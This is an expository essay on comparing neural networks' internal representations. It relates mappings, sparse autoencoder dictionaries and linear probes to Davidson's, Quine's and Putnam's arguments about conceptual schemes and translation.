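# Does mapping between neural networks' internal representations presuppose a shared object?

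## What it means to map one network's representations onto another's

An artificial neural network turns an input (a photograph, a sentence) into an output (a label, a next word) by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number per input, called its activation. Two networks can do the same job with very different activations, so researchers who want to compare them often look for a function that turns one network's activations into the other's. When they find a good one, they tend to say that the two networks represent the same things. They may have shown this, or they may have assumed it when they set up the comparison. It is hard to tell which, because "the same things" and "assumed" can each mean several things.

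*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys comparisons of internal representations in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It traces the problem of comparing them back to John Locke, who wondered whether anyone could find out if two people experience the same color differently. With neural networks, a researcher can at least read every internal value directly.

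### Activations, and why units do not line up

When a network processes a photograph, the activations of a layer with D units form a list of D numbers, which can be treated as a point in a D-dimensional space. Machine-learning researchers call this the network's representation of the photograph at that layer, without implying that the activations have meaning.

Stacking a layer's responses to n photographs gives the activation matrix, with n rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes each row as the whole layer's response to one input and each column as one unit's response to all of them. A second network, given the same photographs, yields a second matrix that also has n rows but may have a different number of columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) begins its statement of the problem with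 this pair of matrices.

One might hope to compare the two matrices column by column, unit 1 with unit 1. That does not work. Training starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers that connect one layer to the next), and nothing in the design of an ordinary network tells unit 7 to become the one that responds to vertical edges. For a network with one hidden layer the reason is visible in the formula. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the output as

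f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and the offset that feed unit j, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and aⱼ holds the weights that carry unit j's activation onward. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swap units 7 and 12 together with all their weights, and the network computes exactly the same function as before, while columns 7 and 12 of its activation matrix trade places. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, an early attempt to match units across networks, started from this fact. The first layer of their image networks had 96 units, which allows about 10¹⁵⁰ orderings of what is functionally one network.

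If two networks differed only in the order of their units, reordering the columns of one matrix would make them match. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes something close to this as common: separate training runs arrive at much the same set of features (the patterns that units respond to) and differ mainly in which unit has which. But networks can also differ in the number of units they use for the same thing. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six units to cover the variation among human faces where another uses five, which would leave one unit without a counterpart. Theiss and colleagues point out that units can also differ in scale. With the popular activation function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling everything that feeds a unit and halving what goes out leaves the network's function unchanged but doubles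 that unit's column in the matrix. A network may also pack more features into a layer than the layer has units, which is called superposition. Each unit then takes part in several features, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, 2026) argues that two networks with identical features can still pack them differently.

### Mappings, from strict to free

A mapping is a function from one network's activation space to another's. Researchers usually fit it, by adjusting it until its output comes close to the second network's activations (or, in model stitching, until the second network can still do its task with what the mapping delivers), though in some cases they can derive it without fitting. Write X for the first activation matrix and Y for the second. The usual families, in order of freedom, are these:

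- A permutation, Y ≈ XP, pairs each unit of one network with one unit of the other. P only reorders columns.
- A rotation, Y ≈ XQ with QᵀQ = I, may mix units together but keeps every distance and angle between rows. Strictly this is the family of orthogonal transformations, which also includes reflections. The search for the best Q goes by the name of Procrustes analysis.
- A linear map, Y ≈ XL, allows any matrix L, so that each unit of the second network becomes a weighted sum of units of the first. Ordinary least-squares regression finds it.
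- A nonlinear map can be anything else, for example another small neural network.

For layers of equal width the families nest, since every permutation is an orthogonal transformation and every orthogonal transformation is linear. The big step is the one from rotations to linear maps. Take a layer with just two units and three photographs, with made-up numbers:

| Photograph | Original | Units swapped | Rotated by 45° | Second unit × 10 |
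|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1.4, 2.8) | (3, 10) |
| Wolf | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (0.7, 3.5) | (3, 20) |
| Teapot | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.7, 0.7) | (0, 10) |
| Distance dog–wolf | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Distance dog–teapot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A linear map takes the first column to the last, where the dog is closer to the teapot than to the wolf.

Choosing which family of maps to allow means judging which differences between networks are real. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) make this point about similarity measures generally in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, where they say that using any of them means assuming that certain transformations are irrelevant. A researcher who allows only permutations treats the order of the units as irrelevant and every other difference as real. A researcher who allows any linear map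 also treats as irrelevant how close the first network places the dog to the wolf.

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map. Klabunde and colleagues record an argument that it should, because a linear layer placed directly after could undo any such map, so the network's behavior need not change. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues that a good measure should ignore rotations and overall scale but not linear maps in general. Part of the case is that a linear map can fit unrelated data. With 1,000 photographs and 4,096 units, a regression has 4,096 free weights to satisfy 1,000 equations for each target unit. Unless some rows of X are linear combinations of others, it will fit Y exactly, even if Y consists of random numbers. Nonlinear maps are even more flexible, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that in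 high-dimensional spaces one of them can probably carry almost any set of activations to any other. The standard precaution is to test the mapping on inputs it was not fitted on, where it can fail. Wu and colleagues, for instance, fit each mapping on four fifths of the inputs and score it on the remaining fifth, in rotation.

### Four things two networks might share

All of these fits rely on paired inputs. Row 17 of X has to correspond to row 17 of Y, either because both networks received the same photograph or because someone has decided that two different inputs correspond, such as a photograph given to one network and its caption given to the other. The regression matches rows by number, not by content, so if the rows of Y were shuffled, it would still return a matrix L, but a useless one. Methods without an explicit mapping also need paired inputs. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances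 with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides the field roughly into methods that learn a mapping between units and methods that compare tables of similarities between inputs, and it sets up both with the same inputs in the same order.

Inputs, then, are one candidate for the object two networks share. The other three are the labels or task they learned from, the distribution of their training data, and the things in the world that the data came from.

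In many experiments the networks share all four. The networks of Li and colleagues all learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, into the same categories, and differed only in their random starting weights. But networks can easily share some of the four without the others. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models that were all trained on ImageNet, but some learned from the labels and others from the images alone, so the models shared data but not a task. They also compared the models on photographs from other collections, so the inputs used for comparison need not be the ones used for training. Two networks trained on separate halves of one archive can share a distribution but no inputs. A network trained on photographs of birds and one trained on recordings of birdsong share little except the birds themselves.

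Once researchers have chosen the inputs, they can test whether two networks share a pattern of relations among their representations, such as dog being near wolf and both being far from teapot. Adding this pattern as a fifth candidate for what the comparison presupposes would mean assuming what the comparison is meant to test.

### Representation and content

The last of the four candidates, things in the world, involves a second sense of "representation". When philosophers say that a state represents a dog, they mean that it is about a dog and can be wrong about dogs. A representation's content is what it is about, if it is about anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) accepts engineers' looser use of the word but objects to arguments that draw conclusions about content from premises about vectors.

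*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three conceptions of representation. On the most permissive, any function of some data that is not constant counts as a representation of that data. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one then represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture all at once, and nothing makes one of these the content. This conception also has no place for error. Landau and Keren illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a state that usually occurs when a dog is present also occurs, one foggy evening, in front of a horse. Either the state is about dogs and is mistaken this time, or it is about dogs-or-horses-in-fog and is correct, and the correlation is the same in both cases.

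*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) observes that interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behavior from its internals, use "feature" both for a direction in activation space and for the property of the input that the direction is supposed to encode. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and what it represents its content. Identifying a network's vehicles and determining what they represent require separate evidence.

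A mapping connects vehicles, the patterns of activation that carry content, without guaranteeing that they carry the same content in both networks. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in one network along which activations rise whenever a statement is false, and maps that direction into a second network, hoping to detect lies there. The mapped direction may track falsehood in the second network, or it may track some quirk of phrasing shared by the false statements in the test set. Even if it tracks falsehood, the second network may not use it, and Williams and colleagues cite an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state should be called a belief only if it drives suitable behavior.

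### Three ways to presuppose a shared object

Saying that a mapping procedure presupposes a shared object might mean that the procedure cannot run without one. Regression on activations, for example, presupposes matched rows in this sense.

Or the shared object might be something without which the result has no meaning. Philosophers of language have studied this sense of presupposition most. The logician Jacek Malinowski quotes P. F. Strawson's definition, on which one statement presupposes another when the truth of the second is "a precondition of the truth-or-falsity" of the first. *Presupposition* (Rumfitt, 1998) repeats the stock example, "Kepler died in misery". If Kepler never existed, the sentence is neither true nor false.

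Finally, the result might be possible and meaningful without the shared object, but we would have no explanation for it. This connection is weaker than the other two, because someone may always find another explanation. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which claims that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, is an example. It explains the networks' agreement by the world they have in common.

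Whether a mapping presupposes a shared object depends on which sense and which candidate object are meant, even in a simple case. One network has learned to name what is in photographs, and another has learned to predict the next word of a text. A researcher collects 1,000 captioned photographs of dogs, gives the photographs to the image network and the captions to the text network, and fits a linear map from one activation matrix to the other on 800 of the pairs. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe published work on aligning image and text representations that is essentially this kind of regression. Suppose the map does well on the 200 held-out pairs.

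To run the procedure, the researcher needed only to be told which caption belonged to which photograph. The networks had different inputs, pixels for one and words for the other, and different tasks. The fit used neither labels nor either network's training data. It also didn't depend on real dogs, since the calculation would have worked just as well with images and captions of a computer-generated animal.

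Whether the result presupposes a shared object, such as dogs, depends on how the researcher words it. "The map predicts caption activations from photograph activations" is true or false whatever those activations are about. But suppose the researcher writes "The map carries the image network's representation of dogs to the text network's representation of dogs." If "representation" has its philosophical sense, this sentence presupposes that each network has a state that is about dogs. If the image network only has states that track fur and grass, the sentence has the same problem as the one about Kepler.

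The map's success on the 200 unseen pairs strongly suggests that the photographs and captions are related. The dogs are an obvious explanation, since each dog shaped both the photograph and, through the person who wrote it, the caption. But there are other possible explanations. Every input was a dog, so the map must have relied on differences among the dogs or their surroundings. If the image network learned from breed labels and the captions mention breeds, shared labels may account for much of the success. If large dogs mostly appear outdoors and small ones on sofas, in both the photographs and the captions, that regularity would account for some of it. To separate these explanations, the researcher would have to test the map on pairs that break the usual pattern, such as Great Danes on sofas.

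## The argument that comparing two schemes requires something common to both

Philosophers were comparing systems of representation long before anyone could read a neural network's activations. They called these systems conceptual schemes, ways of dividing up and describing the world that might differ between cultures, languages or periods of science. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought the metaphysics built into Hopi was so foreign that nobody could calibrate the language with English. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds.

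Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, pointed out that Whorf explained Hopi metaphysics in English and that Kuhn described older science in modern terms. He wrote that different points of view make sense "only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them". But if such a system exists, the schemes are more comparable than Whorf and Kuhn claimed. If the same holds for networks, a researcher who reports that two networks represent things in radically different ways has relied on something the networks have in common.

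### Davidson's argument

The argument against a wholly alien scheme runs as follows:

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language. Speakers of different languages share a scheme if their languages translate into each other, so a scheme amounts to a set of intertranslatable languages.
2. An alternative scheme would therefore be a language that we cannot translate.
3. Nobody can translate the noise of the surf either, so something besides our failure has to mark the untranslatable thing as a language.
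4. The best available mark is that its sentences are largely true. An alternative scheme would then be a language that is largely true but untranslatable.
5. We do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.
6. So we can make no sense of a wholly alien scheme.

Davidson reached the formula "largely true but untranslatable" by looking at how philosophers had described the relation between a scheme and the world. He found two metaphors, that a scheme organizes reality or experience and that it fits reality or experience.

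We can organize something only if it already contains items to arrange. Someone who organizes a closet arranges the shirts and shoes in it, and an instruction to organize the closet itself but not the shirts and shoes would be baffling. Likewise, if a language organizes experience, then experience must consist of items such as losing a button or hearing an oboe, and the language must pick out those items much as ours does. We could discover that it lacks a word for something we have a word for, because we could point to the things our word covers. But we would recognize that local gap because we had successfully translated much of the language, so the metaphor of organizing never leads to a language that we could not translate at all.

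The claim that a scheme fits experience is about whole sentences. The philosopher W. V. Quine had written that beliefs are tested against experience together. A theory can fit all the evidence anyone has so far and still be false, so the defender of schemes must mean all possible evidence, past, present and future. Davidson held that a theory that fits all possible evidence is true, and that saying it fits adds nothing to saying it is true.

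For the link between truth and translation he relied on the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence s of that language, a theorem of the form

s is true if and only if p

where p is a translation of s into the language in which we state the theory. For example, "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if snow is white. Nobody can write the right-hand side without knowing how to translate the left. Davidson saw no hope, then, for a test of alien schemes that separates truth from translation.

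Davidson gave another argument about languages that we can translate only in part. An interpreter who starts from nothing knows at most which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. The interpreter needs some idea of the speaker's beliefs to work out what the sentences mean, but has to know what the sentences mean to work out the beliefs. Davidson's example is a companion who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats, and they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently and hasn't mistaken the boat. To get started, an interpreter must assume that the speaker is right about most things, as the interpreter judges them, which philosophers call the principle of charity.

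*Davidson, Dualism, and Truth* (Goldberg 2012) explains why Davidson's theory needs the principle of charity. Consider the statement that "La nieve es blanca" is true if and only if grass is green. This is correct, because snow is white and grass is green. Tarski could reject it as a bad translation, but Davidson could not assume translation because he was trying to explain it. Charity helps to rule out this pairing, since Spanish speakers say the sentence around white snow. It does not rule out every alternative interpretation, and Quine's proxy functions and Hilary Putnam's permutation argument rely on this.

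If some sentences still resist translation after an interpreter has applied the principle of charity, nothing forces the interpreter to attribute this to a difference in concepts rather than a difference of opinion. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours.

Davidson refused to infer that everyone shares a single scheme. He wrote that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes differ, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one", so anyone who cites him as having proved that all minds share one picture of the world is misreading him.

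### Objections and replies

A scheme might relate to the world in some way other than organizing or fitting it. Goldberg raises this objection and replies on Davidson's behalf that the argument from charity does not depend on either metaphor, and that if it rules out radical partial differences between schemes, it rules out total ones too.

The step from fitting the evidence to being true is easier to challenge. Thompson (1991), in *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content?*, broadly sides with Davidson but allows that this step may beg the question against a realist who thinks a theory could agree with all possible evidence and still be false. One can object similarly to the use of Tarski. His condition is a test for theories of truth stated in our own language, and it does not follow that a sentence must be translatable into our language to be true.

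Thomas Nagel made this kind of objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They can talk with us about a great deal, but they will never understand general relativity. If one of them argued that no concepts could be beyond their reach, he would be wrong. Similarly, there could be beings with concepts that we could never understand, so something may be a scheme even though we could never translate it.

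Davidson had considered a related challenge, in which we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot translate Plutonian. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. This is a good reply to someone who claims to have found an untranslatable language, but Nagel claims only that there could be one. To rule that out, Davidson needs the premise that meaning cannot be hidden from a well-placed interpreter. Goldberg finds this premise in Davidson's later writings, where he held that there is no more to meaning than an adequately equipped person can learn by observation. But Nagel's objection is that there may be more to reality than people like us can learn.

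A more modest reply is that Nagel's example does not involve a wholly alien scheme. We and the permanent nine-year-olds both talk about tables, weather and hunger, and we can translate everything they say, though they cannot translate everything we say. Davidson explicitly set such asymmetries aside. Nagel therefore gives good reason to think that a scheme may have parts we cannot translate, but the two schemes in his example still have much in common.

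Goldberg also asks why Davidson did not conclude that there is exactly one scheme. Davidson later answered that talk of one scheme makes sense only if we understand what it would mean for there to be more than one. Goldberg finds this ad hoc. There is only one set of all logically possible worlds, and we can still say what it is. If the word "scheme" needs a contrast, noises that are not language could provide it.

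### Where Quine and Davidson locate the common element

Even if translation needs something in common, it could be found in more than one place. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. She hears them say "Gavagai" when rabbits run by, and tests whether they assent to the word when she would assent to "Rabbit". Quine described those circumstances in terms of sensory stimulation, so on this view the linguist and her informants share a pattern of input at the eyes and ears.

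In his later work, Davidson located the common element in the surroundings that speaker and interpreter share. According to Ernie Lepore's article *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), many causal chains lead to any utterance, and an interpreter has to choose one cause as what the utterance is about. She does so by reacting to something in the surroundings herself and choosing a cause that her reaction and the speaker's have in common. Davidson called this triangulation because the lines from the interpreter and the speaker meet at the object.

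The two views can lead to different translations of the same word. In "Meaning, Truth and Evidence" (1990), Davidson imagined someone who, whenever a warthog trots by, receives just the stimulation that a rabbit would cause in the rest of us, and says "Gavagai". If we go by stimulation, we should translate the word as "rabbit" and conclude that he is constantly wrong, whereas if we go by the distant object, we should translate it as "warthog" and count him right.

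Quine's answer corresponds to shared inputs and Davidson's to shared things in the world. The network that processes photographs of dogs and the network that processes captions have no inputs in common, so there is little to compare by Quine's standard, though the dogs themselves would satisfy Davidson's. But Davidson was explaining how beliefs get their content, and he had in mind speakers who respond to the world and to each other. Two networks that a researcher feeds from separate files don't respond to the world or to each other in the sense his account requires.

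### Three objects or seven

Hilary Putnam, in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), gave an example of two descriptions that translate into each other and still seem to disagree about what exists. In a world of three individuals, a, b and c, one logician counts three objects. Another holds that the sum of any objects is also an object, and counts seven: a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c and a+b+c. If a is red all over and b is black all over, the sentence "Some object is partly red and partly black" is false for the first logician and true for the second.

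The two logicians can easily translate each other's claims. The one who rejects sums can read the other's "object" as "one or more individuals taken together", so "There are seven objects" becomes "There are seven ways to choose one or more of the three individuals." The one who accepts sums can read the other's "object" as "object with no smaller parts". By Davidson's standard, then, the logicians merely use the word "object" differently, and their disagreement gives no evidence of two schemes.

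Putnam concluded that the question of how many objects there are has no answer until someone adopts a conceptual scheme. Thompson quotes an earlier passage in which Putnam wrote that "objects" do not exist independently of conceptual schemes, and finds this hard to reconcile with the principle of charity, which Putnam accepted. That principle requires us to credit everyone we can understand with our concepts. It then seems that we all share one scheme, and that there are no different schemes for objects to vary with.

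Putnam objected to the idea that the two logicians cut up the same world, as two cooks might cut different shapes from the same dough, because anyone who lists the parts of the dough has already adopted one logician's way of counting. The two descriptions still have some objects in common, since both logicians accept a, b and c, but other pairs of descriptions may have none. A third logician might accept only the whole, and describe it as red here and black there. She would recognize none of the objects that the logician who counts three recognizes, yet the two could still translate each other's remarks about color. So translation requires agreement about which situations make which sentences true, but not a common list of objects.

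### Which premises apply to networks

Davidson's argument is about languages, and an activation space is not a language. It contains no sentences, and a vector such as (3, 1) is neither true nor false. So no activation space could be "largely true but untranslatable", and Tarski's condition has no sentences to apply to. The principle of charity has at most a loose analogue in least-squares regression, which finds the closest fit, much as Davidson's interpreter looks for the reading that yields the most agreement. But the interpreter must assume the speaker is right about most things before she can begin, whereas a regression needs only matched rows and may fit them poorly.

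Davidson's conclusion about alien schemes therefore does not carry over to neural networks. He needed translation, or some substitute for it, to tell a foreign language from noise. A researcher can establish that two image networks work by checking their answers, before fitting any map between them. If no linear map then predicts the second network's activations on new photographs from the first's, the researcher can intelligibly conclude that both networks work but their representations do not correspond linearly. The researcher can also examine both networks' activations directly, whereas Davidson's interpreter must work from within her own language.

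The point about organizing does apply to neural networks, since a layer can be thought of as arranging its inputs. "The dog lies nearer to the wolf in this network than in that one" compares two arrangements only if the dog and the wolf are the same items in both, or at least items that someone has paired. The photographs play the role of the shirts and shoes. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related question when they asked Paul Churchland what two networks' spaces must have in common before anyone can call positions in them similar. Of the four candidates for a shared object, only inputs matter at this point.

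Davidson thought that if two languages had the same subject matter, translation between them would be possible. Shared inputs guarantee much less for neural networks. A network that gave every photograph a random vector could share all its inputs with an ordinary image network, but a map between their representations fitted on some photographs would fail on new ones.

A researcher who says that both networks represent dogs is making a claim about content that the regression alone does not establish. She has picked one cause of their activations out of many (the dog, the fur, the light, the pixels), much as an interpreter does when triangulating.

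Davidson's premises also apply more readily to what language models write than to their activations. M. Beatrice Fazi has argued that a language model, having no senses, builds its own self-contained world. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson to reply. He doubts that we can make sense of such a separate world and suggests that the model's words concern the same world as ours. Denson takes the model's output to be meaningful language, so Davidson's argument at least has sentences to apply to. This doesn't show whether the activations of two such models correspond.

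### Same activations, different features

Sparse autoencoders make a harder test. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions, its dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector of a larger network as a weighted sum of just a few of them. If h is the activation vector, the autoencoder first computes a list of weights z, nearly all of them zero, and then a reconstruction

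ĥ = Wz + b

where the columns of W are the directions and b is a fixed offset. Training pushes ĥ toward h while keeping z sparse. Researchers treat the directions as features and hope that each one stands for something a person can recognize, such as percent signs or Albert Einstein.

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same network take exactly the same activation vectors as inputs. They also share a task, a data distribution and whatever things in the world the original text was about. If that were enough to determine the features, their dictionaries would differ only in order.

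In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders that differed only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. Both learned 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing that maximized average cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once using the vectors that detect the features and again using the columns of W. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

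Only 42 percent of the features passed. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30 percent passed from a dictionary of about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in an autoencoder's dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to characters embedded in longer words.

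Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, report that 94 percent of features in GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size had a match above 0.7, compared with the 42 percent above. But they used a looser test, in which they let several features share a match and compared only the columns of W. Paulo and Belrose also note that these dictionaries were smaller and used an older design (ReLU with a penalty on the weights), whereas their own autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest weights. They found the older design more stable across seeds in their own tests too, so the 42 percent depends partly on the autoencoder.

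The main experiments of Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary rather than the seed, and their results resemble Putnam's puzzle. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six features, one for each color and each shape. A larger one may have nine, one for each combination, because a single "blue square" feature can then replace separate "blue" and "square" features. Asking whether there are six features or nine is much like asking whether there are three objects or seven, and it is just as easy to translate between the two descriptions.

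Real dictionaries translate less neatly. Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, and it broke the Einstein feature down into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Across the whole dictionary, such parts accounted for about 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Larger dictionaries also contained features that smaller ones lacked. A dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" with no close match in a dictionary of 768, whose reconstructions were noticeably worse wherever that feature was active.

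These experiments have a literal version of Davidson's common coordinate system. The directions in both dictionaries are vectors in the same activation space, so researchers can compute the angle between them without fitting a map. The figure of 42 percent would be meaningless without that common space. But the comparison does not presuppose common features, and in this case most features were not shared.

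Two dictionaries can fit the same evidence and still differ. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29 percent of its features strictly matched. They also proved that, under several conditions, such dictionaries must come to agree given enough data. One condition is that the best possible dictionaries all contain the same features, apart from order. This is an assumption for real networks, and the disagreement between seeds calls a similar assumption into question.

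The seeds may disagree less than the lists suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations and counted, for each feature, how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. About half the features returned in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about a tenth in 5 percent or fewer. These shares aren't comparable with the 42 percent, because the test for a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's and the model and dictionary were different. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that often fewer than half of the features stay the same across seeds. In the GPT-2 study, removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction, but removing far fewer stable ones did a lot.

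The unstable features mostly did not reappear individually across runs, but the region of activation space they covered did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but the directions they found within it varied with the seed. If real networks work the same way, different runs find the same region but divide it differently, and neither division is a more correct list of what is there. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they have not shown this for every unstable feature.

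They also ran the procedure on a GPT-2 with its random starting weights. The autoencoders again received identical inputs, but few features recurred across seeds, even though automatic labeling could still produce plausible descriptions of them. The recurrence of half the features in the trained GPT-2 therefore depends partly on what that network had learned.

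## Linear probes and canonical correlation: shared labels and shared inputs

Unlike two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, two different networks do not share an activation space, so comparing them requires a link from outside. Linear probes use a label as that link, and canonical correlation analysis uses a set of paired inputs.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. For an activation vector h it computes

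p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A has one row of weights for each possible label and b has one offset for each. Every row of A produces a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, say "owl" and "not owl", the probe divides the activation space along a flat boundary, with the predicted owls on one side.

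To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on labeled inputs, records the activations, and adjusts A and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p(correct label). The network's weights stay fixed. She then measures the loss or accuracy on held-out inputs, because in a layer with D units, a linear probe can usually fit any assignment of two labels to D + 1 training inputs, even a random one.

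A probe is thus a function from activations to probabilities over labels, which is how Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, defines it. Harding also explains what a low loss on new inputs guarantees. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the label Z before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the activations carry about the label is

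I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

and the probe's expected loss can never be smaller than H(Z | h). If half the photographs show owls, the label has one bit of uncertainty. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about owls.

### One label, two networks

Suppose network A learned to name birds in photographs and network B learned to name birds in sound recordings. A researcher labels some photographs and some recordings as owls or other birds, then trains one probe on A's representations of the photographs and another on B's representations of the recordings. Both probes do well on new examples. She didn't have to pair photographs with recordings, so she could use 5,000 photographs and 800 recordings.

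The two probes don't show that the researcher has found the same thing in both networks. Each probe establishes a fact about one network, and the only link between the two facts is that she used one word for both. Suppose she mixed up her files and labelled all the owl recordings "not owl" and all the others "owl". The second probe would be exactly as accurate as before, with its two rows of weights exchanged. The label "owl" would now pick out owl photographs in A and recordings of doves and sparrows in B, and she couldn't detect the mistake from the probes' accuracy.

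She could turn the two probes into a mapping by using A's probe to predict a photograph's label, then outputting the average of B's activation vectors for recordings with that label. This mapping has only two possible outputs, so it discards everything that distinguishes one owl from another. She could build it just as well from the mixed-up files. A shared label always allows a mapping of this kind, however little the networks have in common.

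If the researcher has paired inputs, she can ask the more informative question of whether B's activations carry information about owls that A's lack. *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures information beyond a baseline, lets a probe take two activation vectors joined end to end. If a probe on the joined vectors does no better than a probe on A's alone, B adds nothing about owls that such a probe can extract. But to join the vectors, she has to decide which recording goes with which photograph.

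### Control tasks and what accuracy shows

A probe's accuracy can mislead even about a single network. A sentence's activations often preserve nearly everything about the sentence, so a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data could learn almost any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

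Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict the part of speech of each word in newspaper text, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "walk" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

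| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could also memorize most of the random tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo.

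The last two rows show that a linear probe predicted part of speech almost equally well from ELMo's second layer and from a network that had never learned anything about how words combine. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to probes on the untrained network relying more on word identity. For example, knowing that a word is "the" is enough to tag it correctly. So even when probes predict a label equally accurately from two networks, one network may have learned something about grammar that the other has not.

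Critics soon questioned the control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single tag in a control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore memorization, which makes it an odd match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that a new kind of probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributed the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode anything about random tags. That assumption looks doubtful, since the tags depend on word identity, which activations usually encode. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggested replacing selectivity with a measure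 of how compactly the labels can be described using the activations, and reported that this needed less tuning of the probe.

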